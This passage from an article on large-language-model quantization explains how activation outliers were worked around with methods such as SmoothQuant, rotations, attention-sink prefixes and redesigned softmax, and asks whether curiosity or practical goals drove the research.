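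The Qualcomm group is the clearest case of a workaround leading to an explanation, because the same three people produced both. In 2021 they restored BERT's accuracy by keeping some activations in sixteen bits. Two years later they described the available fixes as often tedious, because these required retraining, special hardware or extra bits. They wanted to prevent the outliers from forming, so they had to find out what produced them.

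Training new models is the most demanding of these steps, but Xiao and colleagues trained their 160-million-parameter models on a single server with eight graphics processors. However, many of the causal tests come from small models, and the results don't always hold in larger ones. Explicit biases removed massive activations from a small GPT-2 but not from a LLaMA model with one billion parameters.

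### Workarounds that needed no explanation

While Dettmers and colleagues were developing their method, two other teams solved the rounding problem without finding its cause. Their methods, nuQmm and ZeroQuant, give each small group of values its own scale, so an outlier spoils the rounding only within its group. Dettmers and colleagues report that ZeroQuant rounded a 20-billion-parameter model to eight bits with no loss of performance. However, both methods require custom software for the processor.

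*SmoothQuant* moves the difficulty from the activations to the weights. It divides each activation channel by a factor s and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor, which leaves every product unchanged:

(X[token, channel] / s[channel]) × (s[channel] × W[channel, output]) = X[token, channel] × W[channel, output]

Suppose that one channel's activations reach 60, an ordinary channel's reach 1, and the weights for both reach 0.15. Dividing the first channel's activations by 20 and multiplying its weights by 20 brings both to 3. Doing the same to the ordinary channel with a factor of about 2.6 brings both to about 0.39. The outlier channel's activations are now about 8 times as large as the ordinary channel's, instead of 60 times. With a single scale for all the activations, the ordinary channel's largest value goes from about 2 rounding steps to about 16. The weights become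 less even, but they had more precision than they needed.

The division adds almost no computation when the model runs, because engineers can build it into the gains of the preceding normalisation layer. The method relies on large values staying in the same channels from token to token. It works equally well whether those values come from the optimiser, idle heads or anything else.

Rotation methods such as *QuaRot* (2024) spread each outlier over all the channels. For four channels, a suitable rotation is:

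| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

Multiplying the vector (8, 0, 0, 0) by this matrix gives (4, 4, 4, 4). The length is still 8, but the largest value has halved. The benefit is easier to see when the other channels hold small values that the model needs. The table rounds such a vector to a grid with seven steps on either side of zero, roughly what four bits allow:

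| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rounded directly | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Rotated and rounded | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Rotated back | 8.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Direct rounding loses the three small values. Rotation approximately preserves them but introduces a small error in the large one. In a real model, the next block's weights can absorb the reverse rotation because the architecture has no preferred channels. So these methods use theory about the network's symmetry, not about the origin of the outliers.

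NVIDIA's 2025 recipe for pre-training in its four-bit NVFP4 format also uses random rotations, along with a separate scale for each small block of values. It keeps some layers in higher precision and randomly rounds gradients up or down so that the rounding errors average out. Engineers can use all of these measures without knowing why outliers exist.

### Workarounds that used the explanation

*Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (Son et al., 2024) used what researchers had learned about sinks. Its method, CushionCache, places a specially chosen prefix before the text to serve as the attention sink. According to MIT HAN Lab, this reduces activation outliers and so improves quantization.

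The earlier findings suggest that if the prefix becomes the sink, the massive activations will occur there and not in the text. The software can then compute the prefix's keys and values once, in high precision, and round only the rest. In the LLaMA-2-7B example, the four massive activations require a step of about 20.6 on a single rounding grid. The next largest value is 157, so moving all four to a prefix would cut the step to about 1.2. A prefix would help less with channels that are large at every token.

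Most other methods based on an explanation require training a new model. The table shows perplexity after rounding divided by perplexity before, so 1 means no loss. The first row is a workaround, included for comparison.

| Method | Model | What gets rounded | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier channels in sixteen bits (Dettmers and colleagues) | fairseq 13B | Most weights and activations, to eight bits | 1.32 | 1.00 |
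| Gated attention (Bondarenko and colleagues) | OPT-1.3B | Weights and activations, to eight bits | 82 | 2.5 |
| Explicit scaling of head output (An and colleagues) | Small GPT-2 | Weights only, to eight bits | 3.4 | 1.08 |
| Softmax-1 with OrthoAdam | GPT-2, 350 million parameters | Weights only, to four bits | 85 | 1.05 |

The rows use different rounding schemes, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In the last row, the model without the method is OpenAI's original GPT-2, which differs in more than its softmax and optimiser. Even so, the workaround loses nothing at 13 billion parameters and needs no retraining, while the gated model, a tenth of the size, still predicts much worse after rounding. The redesigned models have the advantage of needing no special treatment afterwards, such as a separate sixteen-bit multiplication. They may also matter more as the number of bits falls, since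 Zuhri and colleagues found that softpick's advantage over softmax was largest at the lowest precisions.

Xiao suggests on the MIT HAN Lab site that the built-in sink may partly enable OpenAI's four-bit weights in gpt-oss, though he calls this speculation. The evidence is thin, since the smaller gpt-oss model still has massive activations.

### Curiosity or a practical goal

One could read this history as a case for investigating oddities out of curiosity. Dettmers wrote about the purpose of outliers even though eight-bit inference required a cut-off for them but no theory. Miller says that the supposed bug in the attention formula had been driving him nuts for a week. Sun and colleagues wanted to understand how models work internally, not to repair an engineering failure, and left the practical implications to the end of their paper.

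The history also supports the opposite reading, that practical goals repeatedly led researchers back to the question. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that attention to the separator token works as a no-op, but the idea went largely untested for four years. Researchers at a chip company then tested it directly because they wanted models that were easy to quantize. That goal also gave them a clear measure of success, which was whether a model kept its accuracy after quantization. Two other groups, working on streaming inference and object discovery, later found similar tokens without having set out to study them.

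The second reading explains the discoveries better. Three of the main findings of 2022 and 2023 came from systems that failed in ways their developers could not ignore. But any fix that works meets a practical goal, and *SmoothQuant* and rotation work without identifying the cause. Whether researchers looked for one seems to have depended on how good the available fix was. The Qualcomm researchers did so because the existing fixes added substantial overhead for them, whereas an engineer who can rotate the outliers away has little reason to. StreamingLLM is a partial exception, because its fix added almost no overhead and Xiao still wanted to know why it took four tokens.

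All of this evidence comes from a nuisance that turned out to be interesting. Nuisances that led nowhere didn't produce a comparable series of papers, so this history can't show how often pursuing one is worthwhile. The same papers also report oddities that the researchers didn't pursue. Xiao and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B predicted text slightly worse with a cache of 4,096 tokens than with one of 2,048 (perplexity 9.59 against 9.08), and left the matter to future research. Bondarenko and colleagues also left the failure of clipped softmax in OPT to future research. A fairer test would list every anomaly reported in quantization papers from a single year, such as 2022, and count how many have since been explained.
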